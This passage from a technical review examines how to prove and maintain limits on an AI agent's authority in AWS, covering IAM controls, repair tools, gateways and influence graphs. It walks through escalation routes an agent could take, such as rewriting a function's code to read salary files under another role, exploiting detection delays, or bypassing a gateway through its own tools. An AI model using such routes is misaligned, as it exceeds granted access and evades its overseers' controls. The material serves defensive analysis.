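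A session policy applies to only one session. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes it as an optional parameter that the caller passes when taking on a role. Taking on another role starts a new session with its own parameters. AWS documents inheritance for transitive session tags but not for session policies, so a reviewer should assume that session policies don't survive a change of role. Shevrin and Margalit leave them out of their model because an attacker gains nothing by adding one.

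A session policy can still enforce a limit if it prevents the agent from getting other credentials. It needs an explicit Deny on assuming roles, because a trust policy that names the session directly can allow role assumption even when the session policy doesn't. It must also stop the agent from changing code that runs under other roles. If agent-deploy's session policy had allowed updates to agent-nightly, the original path would have stayed open, because the function's role isn't subject to the agent's session policy.

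SCPs do apply to new roles in covered accounts, including any that the agent creates. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they bind even a member account's root user. They don't apply to the management account, service-linked roles, or a few specific tasks, such as signing up for the Enterprise support plan as the root user. They also don't apply to principals from outside the organisation. If the payroll bucket's policy admits an outside account, and the agent obtains a role there, an SCP on the bucket's account won't block the agent's access.

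Turning SCPs off and on again is also risky. AWS detaches every SCP when an administrator disables them, and re-enabling them restores only the default policy, which allows everything. An invariant that relies on an SCP must therefore include the condition that the SCP is still attached.

RCPs also restrict outside principals because they apply to the resource. *AWS Organizations Policies*, an unofficial guide, says that RCPs don't protect resources in the management account or restrict service-linked roles. It lists only five supported services, including S3, though AWS may have added others since. An RCP that let only billing-report and Auditor read the payroll bucket would help against outsiders, but the original path would still work because it ends with a request from billing-report.

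A permissions boundary seems the best main control for an agent that has to create roles, because the agent can keep working as long as it attaches the boundary to each new role. An SCP is a good second layer, since an agent in a member account normally can't edit it. The SCP could deny changes to AgentCap and the removal of boundaries, so these protections wouldn't depend on AgentCap alone.

AWS uses a similar combination when a software supplier needs temporary access to a customer's account. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, the supplier's temporary permissions work like a session policy, and any role the supplier creates gets a permissions boundary. Nobody can edit the boundary's text after AWS has approved it, so a proof would not need to check whether it had changed.

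### When a check fails

If Step fails, the solver returns a state and a request that breaks the invariant. If the account can reach that state, the fault could be real. Otherwise, the invariant is too weak. A bounded search can look for a path from the current state to the one the solver found. Finding a path confirms that the state is reachable, but finding no path of ten steps or fewer doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

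If the state is impossible, the reviewer can strengthen the invariant to exclude it. In the example, part 2 does this for the uncapped agent-* role. Each addition must also pass the checks, which may show that another is needed. The reviewer may fail to find a suitable invariant even when no path exists.

If the fault is real, the company can remove a permission, which may not disrupt the agent's work. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions of serverless applications (those built from services such as Lambda) with what the applications need, and finds that 18.8% have unnecessary permissions that allow privilege escalation. AWS (2024) added recommendations to Access Analyzer for replacing a policy with a version based on past activity. But that version would keep any dangerous permission the agent regularly uses, such as the one agent-deploy uses every day to update functions.

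Other researchers narrow policies automatically. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe a way to generate a more restrictive version of an existing AWS policy. Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan (2023), in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud*, translate policies into SMT formulas and measure how much they allow, to repair those that allow too much. These methods should reduce the damage a compromised role can do directly, but they aren't designed to find the permission that completes a path. For example, a policy may let the agent change only one function, but if that function is agent-nightly, the agent can still get the salary files.

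The company can also accept a wider limit. Suppose agent-nightly has to keep running as billing-report and the agent has to keep updating agent-nightly. No invariant can then exclude the payroll bucket, because the agent can reach it through agent-nightly. The company may still be able to prove that the agent can make no request beyond what AgentCap or billing-report's permissions allow. To do this, the reviewer redefines bad(q) as any request that neither of them allows and adds billing-report to the roles that the agent may hold. The proof must also cover any steps that billing-report can take. This limit is less reassuring, but the company would know exactly which permissions it is trusting the agent with.

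### How repair tools choose what to cut

Unit 42's tool IAM-Deescalate removes the edges from non-administrators to administrators in PMapper's graph. For each edge, it looks for the smallest set of permissions whose removal would break it, then denies those permissions to the principal at the start of the edge. It leaves the policies that grant them unchanged.

The tool has plan, apply and revert commands, so an administrator can review the plan before applying it and undo it later. PMapper detects 24 of the 31 escalation techniques in IAM Vulnerable, and the tool repairs all 24. It can't repair the other seven, because they don't appear in the graph.

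IAM-Deescalate treats every principal that isn't an administrator as a possible attacker, so it may cut more than is needed to limit one agent. In Unit 42's example with five principals, the tool makes three cuts at role B. If user A were the agent, denying A permission to assume role B would separate it from both administrators with one cut. The tool could also cut too little. In the company with agent-deploy, it would leave the path to the salary files open because billing-report isn't an administrator.

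*Fixing Privilege Escalations in Cloud Access Control with MaxSAT* (Hu, Wang and colleagues) presents IAMPERE, a tool that addresses both problems. The user specifies which entities an attacker controls and which permissions to protect. IAMPERE then looks for the smallest repair to the permission flow graph. A repair can revoke permissions or disable flows, such as by removing a user from a group.

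In their example, an attacker controls user B, who gets two dangerous permissions from a group that also contains user A. Revoking those permissions from the group would stop the attacker but also affect A, who has nothing to do with the attack. The better repair is to remove B from the group and give back the one harmless permission B loses.

IAMPERE chooses a repair using a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every compulsory formula and as many optional ones as possible. The compulsory formulas rule out paths up to a certain length. Each optional formula keeps one existing permission or flow, so the solver changes as little as possible. IAMPERE then uses a closure calculation to check the repaired configuration for paths of any length. If a path remains, it increases the length limit and runs the solver again. A neural network narrows the possible cuts beforehand, because the solver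 alone is often too slow.

On 1,000 generated configurations, with ten minutes for each, IAMPERE repaired 57.6% and IAM-Deescalate 21.6%. IAMPERE also repaired both real configurations, while IAM-Deescalate repaired neither. One of IAMPERE's two repairs needed only 0.5% of the possible cuts. The other took two hours and needed 89% of them, which would probably stop the organisation's legitimate work as well.

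The smallest repair can also miss attacks that the model leaves out. In the agent-deploy example, denying the agent permission to run agent-nightly blocks the three-request path. But if agent-nightly is scheduled to run every night, the agent's new code will still run, and it can itself read the salary files and send them out. This repair does not satisfy the invariant because agent-nightly still runs as billing-report.

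### Published proofs for cloud identity

The closest thing to a published proof of such limits is IAMPERE's closure calculation. In Hu and colleagues' model, steps only add permissions and flows, so the closure K contains everything that any path could produce. K also gives an invariant directly:

Inv(s) = every permission and enabled flow in s is in K

Start holds because K includes everything present at the beginning. Step holds because no step from inside K can add anything outside it. If K contains no protected permission for the attacker, Safe holds too, and the configuration is safe in the model. Hu and colleagues ran the calculation on five real configurations and found privilege escalation in two, which implies that it proved the other three safe.

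The proof applies only to their model, which has no Deny statements, conditions or permissions boundaries. The model therefore can't represent a rule such as AgentCap's, which limits roles that don't exist yet. Hu, Wang, Khurshid and Tiwari claim in their paper on the detector TAC that the same kind of calculation is sound, but its soundness depends on TAC's 219 templates. Their test cases used all but 13 of these.

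Other work covers different parts of the problem. Amazon's patent *Compositional reasoning techniques for role reachability analyses in identity systems* describes how to prove that one role can't reach another, but the only action it considers is taking on a role. Shevrin and Margalit model many more actions but leave proofs of safety to future work. One method they suggest is property-directed reachability, an algorithm that tries to build an invariant automatically so the reviewer wouldn't have to devise one. *Conflux* includes a theorem that bounds a program's authority, but the theorem depends on five assumptions, and its model has one principal and one action instead of a full policy language.

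No published system appears to prove that an agent can't exceed a given limit through any mix of the six kinds of step under AWS's full policy language. The eight checks for agent-deploy apply standard program verification to cloud policies. A company using them would have to write the invariant and describe the steps itself, then pass each question to a policy solver.

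## Keeping the limit valid while the agent works

The eight checks for agent-deploy prove a limit for one role in one configuration of the account. A working agent usually has other credentials, and administrators keep changing the policies that affect it. The reviewer therefore has to start from everything the agent can use, and repeat the analysis when something it depends on changes.

### Listing the agent's credentials

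*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties to an agent's action into five layers: the user who requests a task, the operator who sets up the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools that do the work. An agent can gain authority through any of the other layers or from credentials in files it can read.

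| Source of authority | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The role agent-deploy | The role and any of its sessions that are still running |
| User | An access token for the user's code repositories | Everything the token permits, whatever the task |
| Tools | A reporting tool with its own role | The tool's role, unless the reviewer can rely on how the tool behaves |
| Sub-agents | A helper that queries a database | The helper's role and the roles of its tools |
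| Stored credentials | An access key in a configuration file | The user who owns the key |

People can easily underestimate how much access a user's credentials give an agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a classic access token that covers repositories gives the agent roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. The token may be stored on a tool server where the agent can't read it, but the agent can still use it through the tools.

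The analysis has to start from all these credentials together, because two of them may open a path that neither opens alone. Recall the roles Editor, which can rewrite Auditor's trust policy but can't assume any role, and Runner, which can assume any role that trusts it. Suppose an agent runs as Editor and a user lends it Runner's credentials. With the starting credentials in brackets, the results are:

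Later({Editor}) = false
Later({Runner}) = false
Later({Editor, Runner}) = true

Discarding each user's credentials after a task doesn't close this path. The agent could rewrite Auditor's trust policy during one task and use the new policy during another, since the change stays in place. For an agent that serves several users, the analysis should therefore start from all the credentials they may lend it.

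### What a gateway can establish

Many agent systems send each tool call through a gateway, a program that approves or refuses the call before it runs. A gateway decides only the call it has just received, whereas a solver check can rule out every request of a certain kind. Before the repair to agent-nightly, a gateway would have received one call to update the function and another to run it, both part of agent-deploy's job. The function's new code could then have read the salary files as billing-report without going through the gateway.

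*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it can't edit the rules. The user's software signs each message with a secret key, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message in its session. Attributing text in a document to the account's owner therefore gives that text no authority. The gateway checks the user's role, then the call's arguments (such as file paths, web addresses and recipients), and then how often the tool has run.

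Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. The 14 models with complete results each refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved those tools for owners.

A second test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%.

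These results apply only to calls that go through the gateway. In trials with two agent programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools, the models used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala recommends disabling those tools and keeping secrets on the gateway, which adds a secret to a call only after approving the call. Kodathala notes that even with these measures, a series of permitted calls can together produce an unwanted outcome.

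A gateway can do better if it keeps a record of earlier calls. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, describe one that builds a graph of what the agent has read and done, and runs an SMT solver on it before each action that has an effect. Suppose an agent reads a secret file, summarises it and tries to send the summary over the network. The label "secret" passes from the file to the summary and then to the outgoing message. Only a transformation that the policy trusts, such as a specified redaction step, can remove it. If H[v, secret] means that item v in the graph has the label, and A[v, send] means that v may use the network, the rule is:

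for every v: ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send])

Zhang and colleagues report that FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. But in the two largest test sets, it blocked 69 of the 72 harmless tasks. FAVA scored 84.4% and 90.8% on these sets, while a gateway that refused everything would have scored 84.4% and 92.6%. The main cause seems to be a deliberate rule to refuse tasks whose risk is unclear, even when the solver finds no forbidden flow. FAVA made no mistakes on the other 225 cases, including 190 designed to depend on earlier events, so tracking history seems to help.

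FAVA's rules concern where data may go and which steps must come first. They don't work out which roles a call would make available. To enforce a limit on transitive authority, a gateway would also have to consider the states a call can lead to. It could do this with the invariant from the previous section, by approving request q in state s only if:

allowed(s, q) ∧ for every s′: step(s, q, s′) ⟹ Inv(s′)

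This would have stopped the agent from passing a new role to a function or removing a boundary, even if the account's policies had allowed it. But it works only if every request the agent can cause goes through the gateway, including requests from code it has written.

### Whether an agent can misuse a credential it never received

Another approach is to give the agent fewer permissions from the start. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system in which a small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. The agent gets a permission only if the model selects it and the user's department is entitled to it. A third layer removes risky pairs, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy allows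 that department to combine them.

Noyan gave each permission a weight from one to three according to its risk, then measured how much weight each method removed from an agent that would otherwise have all 15. On 100 test tasks, department limits removed 27.9% and the full system removed 84.4%. However, the agent lost at least one permission it needed in 23% of tasks, and the 84.4% includes those wrongly removed permissions. No version met Noyan's own standard for deployment, which was to make this mistake in fewer than 10% of tasks. All the tasks were harmless requests at a fictional company, so the results don't cover an attacker who words a task to obtain extra permissions.

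Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that the system withholds, however capable the agent is. That is true only if the agent can't obtain the credential later. Before the repair, agent-deploy started without billing-report's credentials but could get them with two permitted requests. If Held* is the set of all principals whose credentials the agent could eventually hold, the argument needs this condition:

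billing-report ∉ Held*

Showing this requires a reachability analysis. Even if the condition holds, a program that has the credential might use it on the agent's behalf, as the reporting program does when it returns salary figures. Noyan lists the expansion of an agent's scope over several steps as an open limitation.

The 84.4% figure has the same weakness, because it counts the permissions withheld from the agent. An agent left with only the permission to update one function would score very well, even if that function ran as billing-report. Task-based scoping can still be combined with a proof. Withholding permissions can't open a new path, so a limit that a reviewer proves for a department's full set of permissions also holds for each task. Analysing a task's smaller set may give a tighter limit.

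### Authority that changes during a task

In the design that Parkinson and colleagues call elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and borrows more as it works. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may ever borrow. Each loan expires after a set time and uses up a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is:

cost = 1/(1 − φ) × (h₁w₁ + … + hₙwₙ)

Here w is the power of a borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h is at least 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. φ is the share of three labels that the session already has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can change or send something outside. One label multiplies the result by 1.5 and two multiply it by 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third. A label stays with the session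 after the permission that caused it has expired.

In a simulated attack, an agent summarising public issues reads an instruction to publish its user's private code. It requests access to one private repository a minute and gets access to eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. It keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, but never gets permission to open a public pull request, even after its access to the private code has ended. Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the design and haven't tested it with real agents.

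Their guarantees assume that the agent can act only through the program that issues its credentials. They call this their most demanding assumption, since tools often contain their own credentials. The price of a permission also doesn't reflect the further access it can lead to. Writing to agent-nightly's code would cost the same as any other write, although it once led to the salary files. A reachability analysis of such an agent should start from the whole envelope, because the agent can request anything in it.

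Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justifies it. In a prototype for trading shares, the evidence comes from tests in normal market conditions. When the market enters a state that the tests didn't cover, the agent's order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and it loses permission to trade live. Both return when conditions do. Each change in authority increases a version number, called an epoch, and every approved action carries the number under which the system approved it. If the numbers differ when the action is about to run, the system refuses it:

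epoch(q) ≠ current epoch ⟹ refuse q

Shajari's prototype rejected an order from an earlier epoch before it reached a simulated broker. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colours did not change the epoch. The test didn't cover changes that happen after the epoch check but before a real broker acts. Epochs also can't help until the system has noticed a change, and Shajari leaves the combined effects of several agents to future work.

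| Proposal | What it decides | What it keeps from earlier steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | The permissions for a whole task | Nothing | 100 harmless test tasks |
| Kodathala | Each tool call | The latest verified message and the number of calls | 15 models on eight attack scenarios; AgentDojo |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each action that has an effect | A graph of actions and labelled data | 801 cases |
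| Parkinson and colleagues | Each request for more authority | Labels, recent requests and the remaining budget | An illustrative simulation |
| Shajari | The agent's current authority, and whether an approval is still current | The epoch of each approval | A trading prototype |

None of the five describes a search for the credentials a permitted call could lead to, so they can't replace the reachability analysis, but they can make its assumptions easier to maintain. For example, Kodathala's gateway keeps secrets off the agent's machine, and Shajari's epochs could cancel approvals that a reviewer's proof no longer covers. Surapani and colleagues likewise name runtime enforcement and limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as the wider field's main unresolved gaps.

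### Acting through other principals

An agent can also cause an outcome by influencing another person or program. Suppose the agent is allowed to write to a code repository outside AWS, and a release program builds the code there and runs it under a role named Release. The AWS policies don't link the agent to Release, because the agent never sends AWS a request. The reviewer has to add this step by hand, with a rule that adds Release to Held if the agent has write access to the repository.

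Parisel (2026) models this kind of influence between agents in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. An agent can influence another either by writing to a resource that the other reads or by communicating with it directly. Parisel treats direct communication as influence in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still send back results containing malicious instructions.

The model then estimates how serious each link is. It places every resource in a tree of organisational units and measures the distance between two actions:

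d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that increases with their sensitivity. Actions on the same resource have distance zero. For a report in the finance division and a deployment policy in engineering, the smallest common unit is Operations, at depth 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

For a link through a shared resource, the model takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For direct communication, it compares all of the two agents' actions. The model adds the link to a graph if the resulting distance is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach in the graph.

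In one of Parisel's examples, an agent needs a second agent's approval to use a resource. The first agent writes evidence to a queue, and the second reads it and decides. Neither agent has excessive permissions by itself, but the first can influence the decision about its own access. The model classifies this as "decision manipulation". It also detects cases where an agent can influence another agent whose access it approves, and chains of influence that connect parts of the company that should stay separate.

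Parisel proves two main results. The first is that the distance satisfies d(x, y) ≤ max(d(x, z), d(y, z)) for any three actions, provided that the largest value of F is less than four times the smallest. The second is that a warning never disappears when the company lowers the threshold or considers a larger group of agents. These results make the scores consistent, but the graph may still omit some ways for one agent to influence another.

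The threshold can remove real influence. In the approval example, the second agent also writes decisions that the first one reads. That link scores about 0.014, below the threshold of 0.21875, so the graph omits it. This is reasonable for ranking risks, but a reviewer who wants an upper limit should set the threshold θ to zero, which keeps every link.

The model also takes each agent's permissions as fixed. Parisel warns that the model doesn't represent time or long series of actions, so it can both underestimate and overestimate risk. If an agent can obtain a new role, that role may let it write somewhere new and influence another agent through what it writes there. A cautious analyst could run a reachability analysis for each agent, add the new permissions to the influence graph, give each agent the permissions of those it can influence, and repeat until nothing changes.

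People are harder to include, because if an administrator reads the agent's suggestions and the reviewer counts that as full control over the administrator, the limit covers the whole account and is useless. The reviewer therefore has to assume something about what the administrator will do, for example that nobody accepts a policy change from the agent until it has passed the eight checks. The resulting limit is a behaviour-based bound in Miller's sense, and it is reliable only to the extent that people follow the rule.

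### When to repeat the analysis

The agent's own changes don't require a new proof if the invariant already covers them. For example, agent-deploy can create a hundred capped roles without weakening the limit. Changes made by anyone else, or changes to the agent's tools, may break one of the proof's assumptions.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| An administrator edits a policy | Whether the new configuration meets the invariant, and every check that relied on the old text |
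| Someone creates a role or function | Whether it meets the invariant; a new function named agent-weekly that runs as billing-report would not |
| The agent gets a new tool, sub-agent or user | The whole analysis, with the new credentials added |
| A developer updates a tool | Any assumption about how the tool behaves |
| AWS adds an action or service | Whether the list of steps is still complete |

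A company could use IAM Access Analyzer to notice some of these changes, but its findings don't appear immediately. AWS gives these delays:

| Change | Time until the findings reflect it |
|---|---|
| Someone adds or edits a resource policy | About 30 minutes for external findings |
| Someone creates or deletes a multi-region access point for a bucket, or edits its policy | Up to 6 hours |
| Someone changes a resource control policy, or AWS's activity log fails to deliver a notice | Up to 24 hours |
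| A change gives an internal principal access to a monitored resource | The next scan; AWS doesn't state the interval |

An external analyzer also covers only the AWS Region (a group of data centres) where the customer has turned it on.

These delays give an agent time to act. Suppose an administrator mistakenly adds an outside account to Auditor's trust policy at 9:00, and the finding appears at 9:30. An agent running under a role in that account could take on Auditor at 9:29. Removing the account from the trust policy doesn't end existing sessions, so the agent could read salary files until 10:29, when its session would reach the one-hour limit on role chaining. If Auditor's permissions allowed it, the agent could also use that hour to create other ways to get access.

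A customer can request a new scan of one resource to confirm a repair. But to prevent exposure, the company has to run its checks before a change takes effect. Its release process could hold back each policy change until the proof succeeds again. For changes outside that process, the company could pause the agent or adapt Shajari's epochs so that approvals from before the change stop working. If the only warning came from Access Analyzer, those approvals would keep working until its finding arrived.

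### The record a reviewer should require

The reviewer should ask for a record that names the exact requests the proof rules out and contains the five entries below, because a statement such as "the agent can't read the payroll bucket" leaves out most of what a later reader needs. The last column gives an invented example for agent-deploy after the repair.

| Entry | What it should contain | Example |
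|---|---|---|
| Starting credentials | Every role, token and key the agent can use, including those behind its tools and sub-agents | agent-deploy and the agent-* roles; no credentials from users; no tools with other roles |
| Steps modelled | The actions included, their assumed effects, and any limit on the number of steps or new resources | Six kinds of step in AWS, with no limit on length; nothing outside AWS |
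| Assumptions about other principals | What administrators, users and programs may do while the limit is in force | No administrator removes AgentCap from a role; no payroll program copies salary data into agent-work |
| Unknown answers | Every timeout, unreadable policy and failed analysis, each counted as possible access | None; the solver settled all eight checks |
| Date of the snapshot | When collection began and ended, since someone may change a policy in between | 1 December 2026, 09:00 to 09:15 UTC; the activity log shows no policy changes during that time |
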